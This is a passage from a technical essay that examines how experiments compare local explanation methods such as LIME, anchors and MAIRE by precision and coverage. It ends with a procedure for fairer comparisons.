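The two versions can make opposite choices. Suppose one explanation of a salary prediction depends on having left school early and another depends on having a doctorate. If the researcher treats education as one feature, the second explanation adds nothing to feature coverage, although it applies to entirely different people. "Never married" and "under 25" use different features, but anchors built on them would cover many of the same people. Covering features suits a user who wants to know what the model uses, while covering inputs suits one who wants to predict its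 outputs.

A LIME explanation with a distance or confidence threshold applies to a definite set of inputs, so submodular pick can select explanations by how many inputs they cover instead of which features they cover. The 2018 anchor paper describes selection by input coverage only for anchors and doesn't specify which method it used for LIME. If LIME's explanations were selected for feature coverage while the experiment measured input coverage, the comparison favored anchors.

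### Choosing between two random forests

In their 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested feature-based selection with a simulated user who had to decide which of two classifiers would work better on new data. The classifiers labeled book or DVD reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a classifier could use it to help predict the class. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped.

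The researchers then trained pairs of random forests with 30 trees each until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1% but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user therefore couldn't identify the better forest from validation accuracy. It saw explanations of some validation predictions and marked every planted feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy. It then counted how many of each forest's validation predictions would change without the marked features and chose the forest with the lower count.

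Across 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better forest most often when shown LIME explanations selected by submodular pick. The advantage over LIME with random pick was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. With either selection method, LIME also did better than a greedy baseline, which explains a prediction by removing the most influential words until the prediction changes.

How often the planted features appear helps explain why submodular pick does better than random pick. If the classes are equally large, each planted feature appears in 15% of validation reviews, so a random review contains 1.5 of the ten on average. A LIME explanation can list only words in the review it explains. With ten random reviews, the chance that none contains a given planted feature is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so random pick misses about two of the ten features on average, and more if LIME leaves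 a planted feature out of its list of important words. Submodular pick chooses reviews whose explanations add features not yet shown, so it should cover most of the planted features with fewer explanations.

This task suits the selection method well, because the simulated user succeeds by seeing as many planted features as possible. The simulated user also recognizes every planted feature on sight, which a real person might not. It never uses an explanation to predict the output for a new input, so the experiment doesn't measure precision or coverage as the anchor papers define them.

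### Coverage as K grows

Ribeiro and colleagues measured both precision and coverage in their 2016 anchor paper. They used the same adult and hospital data and the same boosted trees as in their single-explanation experiment, and increased the number of explanations, K, chosen by random or submodular pick. They kept ε at 0.05 for anchors and set LIME's distance threshold so that a single explanation had an average precision of at least 0.95. Anchors had higher precision and coverage than LIME at every K on both data sets.

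The simulated user needed few anchors, since the two best covered 65% of the adult data and 81% of the hospital data.

A user can reach such high coverage without understanding every kind of prediction. The hospital model has three possible outputs, and with two anchors the user can predict at most two of them. For the adult data, the paper doesn't give the share of people predicted to earn at most $50,000. If that share is high, two rules for the common class could reach 65% coverage without giving the user any information about who earns more.

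In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues balanced the classes, which limits this problem because a user with anchors for only one class then can't cover much more than half the inputs at a precision of 0.95. They plotted coverage against K for LIME and anchors at the same precision, using boosted trees on the adult and recidivism data, and reported similar results for their other models and data. With submodular pick, ten anchors covered about 50% of the recidivism data, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor.

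That jump reflects both showing the user more anchors and choosing them better. If a random anchor covers a given input with probability p, at least one of ten independently drawn anchors covers it with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. For a fixed average p, the average of this expression is highest when p is the same for every input. Ten random anchors with an average coverage of 4.8% therefore cover at most 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or 39%, of inputs on average. Selection accounts for at least 11 percentage points of the 50%, and more if random anchors tend to cover the same inputs.

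The way explanations were selected also affected which method had better coverage. With random pick, neither LIME nor anchors was consistently better. For single explanations of the boosted trees, average coverage was 20.2% for LIME and 9.7% for anchors on the adult data, but 2.6% for LIME and 4.8% for anchors on the recidivism data. With submodular pick, anchors had better coverage on both datasets.

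The ranking can change because submodular pick uses the best explanations a method produces and ignores the rest. Suppose one method produces 100 explanations that all cover the same 5% of inputs, while another produces ten that each cover a separate 5% and 90 that cover almost nothing. A single random explanation covers 5% of inputs on average for the first method and about 0.5% for the second. Ten selected explanations together cover 5% for the first and 50% for the second. Anchors may have a similar advantage, since some have one condition and cover many people while others have nine and cover hardly anyone.

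### Why precision can fall

A set of explanations can be imprecise as a whole even if each one is precise. For example, ten rules might all predict the same class, each covering 100 inputs and getting 95 right, for a precision of 0.95. If all ten are right on the same 95 inputs, but each is wrong on five inputs that no other rule covers, their union covers 145 inputs and is right on 95. Its precision is 95/145, or about 0.66.

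Precision falls steadily as the user sees more of these rules, to 0.90 with two rules and 0.79 with five, because the user's predictions are wrong for every input added after the first rule. Submodular pick can't detect this, since it counts new inputs without checking whether the predictions for them are right. It would select one of these rules, which adds five wrong predictions, over a rule that adds four correct ones.

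This example is the worst case for rules of equal size that predict the same class. If each of K rules covers n inputs and is wrong on a share ε of them, the union contains at least (1 − ε)n correct inputs and at most Kεn wrong ones. Its precision is therefore at least

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + Kε),

which is 0.66 for K = 10 and ε = 0.05. In the best case, the rules share their five wrong inputs and each has 95 correct ones of its own, so the union's precision is 950/955, or 0.99. If the rules don't overlap at all, it stays at 0.95.

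Submodular pick helps limit the loss of precision because it encourages low overlap between anchors. If an anchor's error rate is at most ε and a share q of its inputs are new to the set, its error rate on the new inputs is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.05, that limit is 5% when all the inputs are new and 10% when half are. In the worst-case example q is 0.05, so the anchor can be wrong on all the new inputs. The risk is greatest for the last anchors chosen, when most of the remaining ones add few new inputs. A researcher can reduce it by stopping once only a small share of the next anchor's inputs would be new, even if the set has fewer than K anchors.

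The published experiments don't show how much precision falls in practice. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that anchors stayed more precise than LIME as K grew, but gave no figures for either method. The 2018 plots show only coverage, with both methods at the same precision.

The selection method could subtract a penalty for each new wrong prediction, since the black-box model's outputs on the validation set are available. But coverage with a penalty no longer has diminishing returns. Suppose a rule gives correct predictions on three inputs and wrong ones on two, and the penalty for a wrong prediction equals the reward for a correct one. The rule adds 1 to the value of an empty set, but it adds 3 if another rule in the set already gives the same two wrong predictions. Because a rule can add more to a larger set, the proof of the 1 − 1/e guarantee no longer works.

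## Later experiments on small sets of local explanations

Ribeiro and his co-authors published coverage figures for growing sets of anchors but did not report how precision changed. Several later studies varied the number of explanations and measured both coverage and agreement with the black-box model. Their results are hard to compare because each group defined coverage differently or had its own rule for choosing which explanation to apply to a new input.

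*MAIRE* (Sharma, Reddy and colleagues, 2020) combined box-shaped rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) tested sets of anchors with and without a limit on their number. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) selected explanations that each apply within a fixed radius. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) reduced hundreds of local explanations, mostly linear models, to a handful.

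| Study | Coverage counts inputs that | Explanation that predicts a new input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharma and colleagues | satisfy at least one rule | majority vote among the rules it satisfies |
| Müller and colleagues | satisfy at least one rule | the most accurate rule it satisfies |
| Li and colleagues | lie within the radius of at least one explanation | no policy for disagreements |
| Seppäläinen and colleagues | at least one explanation predicts to within a set error | the one matched to the nearest training input |

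A user can check a rule or a radius without running the black-box model. But checking whether an explanation's error is small enough requires the model's output, which is what the user is trying to predict.

### Precision in growing sets of rules

A MAIRE rule gives a lower and an upper bound for each feature it mentions, so the inputs that satisfy it form a box. The method looks for the box that covers the most inputs while keeping precision above a target. The number of inputs inside the box changes in jumps as a boundary moves, so Sharma and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth approximation that a gradient-based optimizer can use.

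The researchers trained a neural network on three quarters of each of three data sets: adult, abalone (predicting the number of rings in a shell) and German credit. They generated explanations with a target precision of 0.95, added them one at a time to a set, and measured coverage and precision on the remaining quarter. LIME and anchors used submodular pick, and all three methods used the same discretized data.

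MAIRE had the highest coverage on all three data sets and needed the fewest explanations to reach its maximum. It also lost the least precision as explanations were added, while LIME lost the most. On German credit, LIME covered more than anchors, whereas Ribeiro and his co-authors had found the reverse with submodular pick on their own data. That result is weak evidence about which method is better, because LIME's extra coverage may have come with lower precision. The paper also doesn't explain how its simulated user decided where a LIME explanation applied.

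MAIRE's advantage may come partly from how it selects rules. Sharma and colleagues describe their greedy step as adding the rule that increases coverage most, but also as adding the one with the largest *symmetric difference* from the current set. These aren't the same. If the set covers the inputs in S and a candidate covers those in A, the symmetric difference has size

|A \ S| + |S \ A| = |S| + (new inputs) − (overlapping inputs).

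S is the same for every candidate, so this criterion ranks candidates by the number of new inputs minus the overlap. Suppose one rule adds 60 inputs and overlaps the set on 30, while another adds 40 with no overlap. Submodular pick would choose the first rule, but symmetric difference would choose the second, because 40 is more than 60 − 30. Low overlap limits how far precision can fall, so this criterion could also help a set of anchors.

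Müller and colleagues found that precision can also rise as a set grows. They trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 data sets and built anchors with a target precision of 0.9. In one condition, they capped the number of anchors at the number of rules their own method, CFIRE, had produced for the same network. In the other, they kept adding anchors until coverage of the selection data stopped growing. The table gives test-set averages for five data sets. F1 combines precision with coverage, so it falls when rules leave many inputs without a prediction.

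| Data set | Anchors: limited | Anchors: unlimited | Precision: limited | Precision: unlimited | F1: limited | F1: unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home-equity credit | 14.0 | 68.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Spam | 8.7 | 21.7 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer | 3.3 | 12.9 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Wine | 4.3 | 10.4 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Vehicle | 19.5 | 36.6 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

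Removing the limit raised average precision on ten of the 14 data sets and lowered it on two. The policy for disagreements probably explains part of this. Suppose a broad rule covers 100 inputs and is right on 85, and a narrower, more accurate rule is right on ten of the 15 errors. If the more accurate rule decides, the pair is right on 95 of the 100 inputs. Under a majority vote, those ten inputs would be ties, and the user would need another policy to settle them.

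The limited sets also often had no rules for some classes. Müller and colleagues counted a set as adequate if its precision was better than chance and it had at least one rule for every class. Limited sets of anchors failed this test for 564 of the 700 networks, and unlimited sets failed for 65. On the home-equity data, which have two classes, the limited sets failed for all 50 networks despite containing 14 anchors on average. Their precision was well above chance, so they probably failed because one class had no anchors. CFIRE's rules did better than the same number of anchors on 13 of the 14 data sets, although the spreads across networks overlapped on five.

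### The average explanation and the worst one

Li and colleagues replaced greedy selection with an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each candidate explanation has a fixed radius and applies to every input within it. The program chooses at most K explanations that together cover as many inputs as possible, provided the set's *fidelity* is at least φ. A solver that runs to completion finds the best set, whereas submodular pick guarantees only about 63% of the best coverage.

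Li and colleagues define the fidelity of a set as the lowest precision of any explanation in it. Suppose one explanation covers 90 inputs and is right on 88, while another covers ten different inputs and is right on five. The mean precision is 0.74 and the pooled precision is 0.93, but the set's fidelity is 0.50. An explanation that covers few inputs can therefore disqualify a set that is right on almost all of them. They chose this strict measure with healthcare in mind, where every patient should receive a minimum standard of care.

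Adding an explanation to a set can raise the set's average precision but not its minimum precision. Even a high minimum doesn't guarantee that the user's predictions are precise. The ten rules in the earlier worst-case example would have a fidelity of 0.95, but their combined precision is only 0.66.

The integer program in the preprint is also looser than this definition. Let z_ij be 1 if the program counts input j towards explanation i, and let m_ij be 1 if the explanation predicts the black-box output correctly there. For each explanation, the program requires

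Σ_j (m_ij − φ) · z_ij ≥ 0.

The program's other constraints stop it from counting inputs outside an explanation's radius, but none makes it count every input inside. Suppose an explanation has 100 inputs within its radius and is right on 72. Its precision is 0.72, so it should fail when φ = 0.9. But the solver can count the 72 correct predictions and only eight of the wrong ones, giving a precision of 72/80 = 0.9. A user couldn't leave out the other 20 inputs without knowing the model's output. Requiring the program to count every input within the radius of a selected explanation would fix this, and the software used in the experiments may have done so.

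The main experiment used records of 779 people from a study of Parkinson's disease. The black-box model was a random forest that predicted either whether a person had the disease or which of five groups they belonged to (four patterns of progression and a healthy group). At every K, the integer program covered more people than submodular pick or anchors. It also had higher coverage than both on a second data set, where a model used sensor readings to predict whether older people were lying in bed, sitting or getting up.

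Li and colleagues also compared their sets with decision trees trained to imitate the random forest on every input. With two classes, the trees did at least as well. With five, the selected explanations had a fidelity of 0.9 and covered 40–50% of the patients, while the trees had a fidelity of about 0.7 and covered everyone. The explanations therefore matched the forest's prediction for roughly 36–45% of all patients, and the trees for about 70%. Someone who can refer the remaining patients to a specialist may prefer the explanations, but neither method is better on both fidelity and coverage. The trees may also have higher fidelity on the patients the explanations cover than they do overall.

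In their own comparison of MAIRE with decision trees, Sharma and colleagues dealt with this problem by leaving out any input that either method failed to cover. On the remaining inputs, MAIRE was more precise at almost every limit on the number of conditions per rule.

### Choosing which explanation to apply

In Seppäläinen and colleagues' definition, a set S covers an input z if the error of its best explanation there is at most ε. Coverage is the share of inputs for which

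min over i in S of ℓ(g_i(z), f(z)) ≤ ε,

where g_i is an explanation, f is the black-box model and ℓ measures the error. This definition is more generous than the simulated user's coverage, because the minimum selects the best explanation after seeing f(z).

The difference is clearest when the model has two classes and each explanation predicts one of them. Suppose a set contains one explanation that always predicts "≤ 50K" and another that always predicts "> 50K". For every person, one of the two is right, so coverage is 100%, but the user has not learned whom each explanation applies to. Similarly, if five explanations each predict a class at random for every input, at least one is right on 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, of inputs, but a user who picks one of the five is right half the time.

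A user needs a rule a(z) that picks an explanation without access to f(z). If the chosen explanation fits the input, at least one explanation in the set fits it, but the converse doesn't hold. The share of inputs that some explanation fits is therefore an upper limit on the share that the user can predict correctly. The gap between the two shares should usually be smaller in these experiments than in the two examples, because the explanations had to match a class probability or a number, which is harder to match by chance than one of two classes.

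Seppäläinen and colleagues' test-set results avoid this problem. They first match each training input to the explanation in S with the lowest error there, which requires the model's output. For a test input, they use the explanation matched to the nearest training input, which doesn't require the model's output for the test input. Test error therefore includes any error from choosing the wrong explanation. On synthetic data with four clusters, each generated by its own linear model, this procedure gave most test inputs an explanation that matched their cluster.

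A program can easily look up the nearest training input, but to reproduce the results, a person with the five linear models would also need the training data and a record of which model belongs to each row. An anchor or a MAIRE rule needs neither because it includes the condition for applying it.

### How many explanations are enough

Seppäläinen and colleagues used twelve data sets, half for classification and half for predicting a number. They typically started with 500 local explanations from a method such as LIME and selected k of them greedily, to maximize coverage, minimize average error or balance the two. Test error fell quickly as k grew, then leveled off at about k = 5, where it was often equal to or lower than the full set's. All three methods did better than picking explanations at random. Selecting for coverage alone gave higher test error than the other two, which took average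 error into account.

Five explanations may do better than 500 because of how the method selects them. With the full set, a test input gets an explanation that may fit few inputs other than the nearest training input. The method usually selects explanations that fit many training inputs, and these are more likely to fit a new one.

Five linear models and five anchors are not equivalent, though, because each anchor predicts only one class in one region. Plotting LIME and anchors against the same K does not account for this difference. On the home-equity data, Müller and colleagues needed about 68 anchors to reach maximum coverage.

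In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) scored words by how often they served as anchors across a collection of short texts. They then removed varying numbers of the top words, up to 20, and measured how far the predicted probability of the class fell. A score that favored common words such as "the" and "to" did about as well as one that picked out words such as "waste" and "price" in product reviews. This test shows whether the words affect the model but involves no predictions by a user, so the two lists could still differ in how well they help a reader predict the model's output.

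On the adult data, Seppäläinen and colleagues found that a single sparse linear model fitted to all the data had lower test error than even the full sets of local explanations. Its error was within the tolerance for only about 60% of inputs, while the local sets had higher coverage and lower error on the training data. The local sets may have done worse on the test data because the nearest training input pointed to the wrong explanation, or because the explanations fitted the training inputs too closely. Measuring coverage on the test set would help to distinguish these possibilities. If most test inputs were fitted by some explanation in the set, the main problem would be choosing the wrong one. In both cases, a user with the global model would have made better predictions on this data set without having to choose an explanation.

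## Setting parameters so that the comparison is fair

A LIME explanation doesn't state where it applies, so the researcher's rule for applying it can determine which method performs better. Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2016 that anchors had higher coverage than LIME on the adult data with boosted trees. But in 2018, with the same data and kind of model, the average LIME explanation had about twice the coverage of the average anchor at the same precision.

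### How the two papers matched LIME to anchors

Either method can usually cover more inputs by accepting more errors, so each paper used a matching rule, which sets LIME's parameter so that LIME is as precise as anchors.

In 2016, the researchers built anchors with ε = 0.05 and picked r so that LIME's average precision at K = 1 was at least 0.95. They kept the same r for larger K.

Of the two simulated users in 2018, *lime-n* (n for naive) applies LIME everywhere and *lime-t* (t for threshold) uses a confidence threshold. If g(z) is the linear model's estimate of the probability of one of two classes, lime-t makes a prediction when

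max( g(z), 1 − g(z) ) ≥ t

and abstains otherwise. For each combination of data and model, the researchers tuned the confidence threshold t until lime-t's average precision on the test set equaled that of the anchors. So in 2016 they matched LIME to the precision that anchors were supposed to reach, and in 2018 to the precision that anchors did reach.

The symbols τ and ε are easy to confuse because their meanings differ between the two papers. In the 2016 paper, τ is LIME's distance threshold and ε is the error rate an anchor may have. In the 2018 paper, τ is an anchor's target precision and ε is a tolerance in the search for rules.

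The table gives the 2018 averages in percent. Lime-n has no coverage column because it always covers everything.

| Data set | Model | Precision: anchors | Precision: lime-n | Coverage: anchors | Coverage: lime-t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult | Boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult | Neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
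| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism | Boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans | Logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans | Boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans | Neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision columns compare methods that answer for different shares of the inputs. On the adult data with boosted trees, lime-n correctly predicts the model's output for 81% of all test inputs, while the average anchor does so for roughly 9%. Lime-n is less precise because it answers for every input. Ribeiro and colleagues treat high precision as a prerequisite, so they count this against LIME, but someone who had to predict for every person would do better with lime-n than with one anchor. The researchers had balanced the classes, so always giving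 the same answer would be right only about half the time.

The coverage columns are a fairer comparison. Lime-t has higher coverage in five of the nine cases. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that LIME can't outperform anchors even with tuned thresholds. That is about right on average, since mean coverage over the nine cases is 12.7% for anchors and 11.9% for lime-t. But lime-t covers at least twice as much as anchors in all three cases on the adult data, while anchors cover two to three times as much as lime-t on the loan data.

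### Why the adult result changed

The researchers changed at least three things between the two papers, and any of them could have affected the result on the adult data.

The new rule for the simulated user helped LIME, which did worse in 2018 with a distance threshold than with a confidence threshold. This is probably because distance normally counts every feature, including those left out of the explanation. Suppose a LIME explanation has five weights, and a new person matches the explained one on those five features but differs on the other seven. A user following the distance rule may abstain, even though the linear model gives both people the same output, which is all that a user with a confidence threshold considers.

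The 2018 algorithm should have found broader anchors than the 2016 one. The 2016 algorithm builds one rule at a time and can't undo a poor choice. The 2018 algorithm is a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most precise candidate rules at each step, extends each with one more condition, and returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the precision target. Broader anchors would have widened anchors' lead on the adult data, so the change of algorithm can't explain why they lost it.

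Rebalancing the classes probably put anchors at a disadvantage. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) lists 24% of the people in the adult data as earning more than $50,000. If a model's predictions split the same way, the odds that it predicts "≤ 50K" for a random person are 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. A precision of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so by Bayes' rule an anchor for this class must apply about six times as often to people with that prediction as to everyone else. With balanced classes the odds start at 1 to 1, so the anchor must apply 19 times as often, and fewer short rules can do that.

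Rebalancing made high precision harder for LIME too, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the change came from rebalancing. The new rule for the simulated user is probably the main cause, since Ribeiro and colleagues tested it directly and found a difference in the right direction. With two settings for each of the three changes, there are only eight combinations, so all of them could be run with simulated users to measure each effect separately.

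### Target precision is not achieved precision

A target precision of 0.95 usually produces anchors with a higher precision. Takemura and Inoue used that target on 13 data sets with three kinds of model, and the anchors' average precision on held-out data was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all 39 cases.

Anchors overshoot the target precision partly because precision changes in steps as conditions are added. If one condition gives a precision of 0.93 and adding a second gives 0.99, the method has to return the longer rule. It also requires statistical confidence that a rule's precision is above the target, so it often rejects rules that only just meet it. But anchors can fall short of the target on real inputs, as they did on the recidivism data with the neural network (93.4%).

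In the 2018 table, this matters most for the loan data. With logistic regression, the anchors were wrong on 0.3% of the inputs they covered, although the target allowed 5%. Lime-t had to match that 0.3%, so it presumably abstained on many inputs that it could have covered with an error rate of 5%. Anchors had higher coverage in four cases, including all three loan models, which were also the three cases where anchors were most precise. A user who needs a precision of 0.95 can't tell from these figures which method would cover more.

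Loosening only LIME's parameters would be unfair to anchors, which would also cover more inputs if their precision target were lower. The better approach is to adjust both methods on held-out data until each reaches a precision of 0.95.

Takemura and Inoue compared their method with anchors without this step. Their method takes rules directly from the trees of a tree-based model and has no precision threshold. On the adult data with LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree program, its rules covered 79% of inputs with a precision of 0.87, while anchors covered 1% with a precision of 1.00. If the model predicts "≤ 50K" for about three quarters of people, always giving that answer would cover everyone with a precision of about 0.76, so the rules' 0.87 is only a modest improvement. These results don't show which method would cover more inputs at a precision of 0.95.

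### Methods matched at K = 1 can drift apart

Two methods that have the same precision with one explanation may differ with ten, because the errors of their explanations may overlap differently. This doesn't affect the 2016 ranking, because LIME had both lower precision and lower coverage than anchors at every K, and shrinking r to restore its precision would only have lowered its coverage further. In the MAIRE comparison, Sharma and colleagues set a common precision threshold only for individual explanations, which didn't keep the three methods' precision equal as the sets grew.

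The way researchers choose which explanations to show can make the precisions unequal even at K = 1. Suppose 90 LIME explanations are narrow, with a precision of 0.97, and ten are broad, with a precision of 0.77. Their average precision is exactly 0.95, so r appears to be set correctly, but submodular pick will show the user one of the broad ones. Anchors are less exposed to this problem because each anchor has to reach the target precision on its own.

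To correct drift, one can measure the combined precision of the whole set at each K and raise the anchors' precision target, or LIME's threshold, only as far as necessary. Setting the anchors' target in advance for the worst case would sacrifice a lot of coverage to guard against a pattern of overlap that may never occur. For ten equally broad rules that predict the same class, keeping their combined precision at 0.95 in the worst case takes a target of about 0.995 for each.

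Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain how they kept the two methods equally precise in their 2018 plots of coverage against K. They may have tuned the threshold t once, for single explanations, in which case LIME's precision could have changed as K grew. Or they may have tuned it again for every K, which would have kept the precision equal but given the simulated user a new threshold tuned on the test set each time. The paper links to its experiment code, which is the place to check before repeating the experiment.

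### A threshold that no user could know

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that tuning t on the test set is "cheating". The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91%, often with large differences between models on the same data set, so a person couldn't reuse a threshold learned from one model on another. Someone who used 91% everywhere would probably be precise enough in all nine cases but would abstain far too often in most of them. At 67%, they would usually be wrong more often than with anchors.

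LIME had help that no real user would get, so the 2018 results are stronger evidence where anchors cover more than lime-t than where lime-t covers more. Any advantage for lime-t may depend on that help.

Tuning the threshold on a separate set of inputs stops it from fitting chance patterns in the test set, but the user still has to find out what the threshold is. The software could print it beside the weights, with an instruction such as "rely on this explanation only when the total is above 0.8". That would be a reasonable version of LIME to test, since the anchor method also queries the black-box model to decide where its explanation applies, and it gives the user those conditions.

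If a threshold is printed with LIME explanations, each explanation should arguably have its own. Every anchor has its own conditions, but lime-t uses one value of t for all of a model's explanations. The table shows two invented explanations at two thresholds.

| Explanation | Coverage at t = 0.6 | Precision at t = 0.6 | Coverage at t = 0.9 | Precision at t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
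| A | 30% | 0.96 | 10% | 1.00 |
| B | 30% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.95 |

With a shared threshold of 0.6, average precision is 0.88, which is too low. Raising the threshold to 0.9 for both A and B gives a precision of 0.975 but a coverage of only 10%. If A uses 0.6 and B uses 0.9, each has a precision of at least 0.95 and average coverage is 20%. Sharing the 0.9 threshold therefore halves LIME's coverage, even though the linear models are no less accurate.

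### Distance in many dimensions

A distance threshold is hard to set well when there are many features. In the earlier example, where two patients differ on each of 100 features with probability one half, coverage rises from about 3% at r = 40 to 54% at r = 50 and 98% at r = 60.

Ten features create a different difficulty, because r can take so few values. Moving from r = 4 to r = 5 raises coverage from 38% to 62%. If LIME's precision is 0.96 at r = 4 and 0.94 at r = 5, the 2016 rule of "at least 0.95" selects r = 4, and LIME loses 24 points of coverage because of a two-point difference in precision. Plotting both settings, rather than reporting only the selected one, would reveal this.

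The simplest remedy is to measure distance only on the features in the explanation. With five weights and r = 0, the simulated user applies the LIME explanation only to inputs that match the explained input on all five features, which is the same kind of condition as a five-part anchor. With r = 1, one feature may differ. With this distance, a LIME explanation and an anchor differ mainly in what they predict, so it is easier to see why one does better.

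### Bins can favor one method

Takemura and Inoue point out that LIME and anchors need numerical features divided into bins, while modern tree-based models can split a feature at any value. A badly placed bin can make a simple model look complicated. Suppose a model predicts "≤ 50K" for everyone under 30, and one bin runs from 28 to 37. For a person aged 29, the condition "age between 28 and 37" has a precision of only about 0.2, since most people in that bin are 30 or older. The anchor method would have to add other conditions, even though the model uses only age.

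MAIRE doesn't need binned data, and Sharma and colleagues used it only to make the comparison with LIME and anchors fair. They also ran MAIRE on the original data. Its coverage was similar with and without bins on the adult and abalone data, but much higher with bins on German credit. They call this an anomaly that needs further investigation.

Overfitting is one possible explanation, because German credit has only 1,000 rows and 20 features. A box with freely chosen bounds can fit so tightly around the training rows that it doesn't cover new inputs just outside it. Binning moves each bound out to the next bin edge. If this is right, the shared bins helped MAIRE on German credit, and its lead over LIME and anchors there may be partly due to the preprocessing.

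Using the same bins for every method is therefore only a starting point. Researchers can also run each method in its natural form and try several sets of bins, choosing the edges from the training data. If the ranking of methods changes with the edges, it partly reflects the choice of bins. Some anchor-like methods avoid this problem by handling continuous features directly. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) mentions one, Amoukou and Brunel's Minimal Sufficient Rules.

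### Explanations of comparable length

A simulated comparison with no limit on explanation length favors LIME. An extra weight usually lets LIME's linear model follow the black box more closely, and the simulated user can add up 50 weights as easily as five. An extra condition, however, can reduce an anchor's coverage but never increase it.

In their 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues limited LIME explanations to five terms, and the anchors had between one and five conditions. The same limits would suit a simulated experiment, but for some inputs there may be no short rule that reaches the target precision. The researcher can count such an input as having no explanation, which lowers average coverage, or accept a less precise rule. MAIRE produces a less precise rule in this case. It first removes conditions that can go without precision falling below the target, and if the rule is still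 too long, it removes others even if precision does fall below the target. A MAIRE rule with a target of 0.95 may therefore have a lower precision, even on the data used to build it.

The number of conditions also depends on how a program encodes the data. For LightGBM on the adult data, Takemura and Inoue report that anchors had an average of 93.6 conditions, compared with 4.94 for their own method, although the data set has only 12 features. The anchors probably contained conditions on encoded columns, such as a separate yes-or-no column for each occupation, and a reader could summarize many of those conditions in one.

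On the same data with a random forest, the anchors averaged 3.07 conditions and covered 36% of inputs instead of 1%. Takemura and Inoue suggest that anchors cover less when the model is more complex. But the random forest had more trees than the LightGBM model (240 against about 206), and its trees could be deeper (nine levels against five). A difference in how the two models' inputs were encoded seems at least as likely to explain the drop in coverage, and is worth checking before treating the drop as a property of anchors.

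The 2018 anchor search also has settings, including the number of candidate rules it keeps and how precisely it compares them. Ribeiro and colleagues chose values they considered reasonable and left the effect of changing them to future work. If a researcher tunes LIME's threshold carefully and leaves anchors at their defaults, some of the difference in coverage may come from the tuning.

### When each method leads on one measure

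Many papers skip matching and report average precision and average coverage side by side. That is enough if one method is better on both. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, July 2026) shows the difficulty when neither method is. It explains models that recognize objects from 3D point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. The method divides the points into regions. It then looks for the smallest group of regions that preserves the prediction at least 85% of the time when the other regions are replaced with pieces of other objects.

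MiSS had a precision of 87.0% and a coverage of 14.9% with a neural network called PointMLP on ModelNet40, a standard collection of 3D shapes. Anchors had a precision of 58.6% and a coverage of 35.2%. Both methods were also tested with a second network and a second collection of shapes, and MiSS had higher precision and lower coverage than anchors in all four combinations.

Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. For every 1,000 inputs, a user with MiSS would make about 129 correct predictions and 19 wrong ones, and a user with anchors would make about 206 correct and 145 wrong. Anchors therefore give 77 more correct predictions but also 126 more wrong ones. They are better only if a wrong prediction does less than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Most users would probably choose MiSS given this tradeoff, but the two averages alone don't determine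 which method is better.

Comparing the methods at the same precision could change the result. The anchors' precision of 58.6% is far below any target that Ribeiro and colleagues would have used, and adding regions to the anchors would raise their precision and lower their coverage. At a precision of 87%, anchors would be better than MiSS if they still covered more than 14.9% of inputs, and worse if they covered less.

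Coverage also has a different meaning in this experiment. Xing and Lagniez measure it on randomly perturbed versions of the input, as the share that retain every region in the explanation, and not on other objects. Their settings keep a region with probability 0.5. If the program decides this independently for each region, an explanation with k regions has an expected coverage of

0.5^k,

which is 50% for one region, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. The published figures fit this well, since no method's coverage on the point clouds is much above 50%. The higher coverage of anchors would then mean only that they used fewer regions, typically one or two where MiSS used two or three. These results are informative about length and precision, but they don't tell a user how many new objects an explanation applies to.

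### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Divide the data into four parts: one to train the black-box model, one to produce explanations, one to tune parameters and one for the final test.
2. Give every method the same features, the same maximum length and a similar number of calls to the black-box model. Run methods that don't need bins both with and without them.
3. Write down how the simulated user decides whether each kind of explanation applies and what it does when explanations disagree. For LIME, test both a distance threshold and a confidence threshold, and assume that the user sees the chosen value.
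4. Choose several levels of precision that a user might need, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. At each K, select the explanations and use the tuning data to adjust every method until its whole set achieves each level.
5. Freeze the settings and run the test. Report achieved precision alongside coverage, as well as the length of the explanations and the share of inputs in each predicted class.
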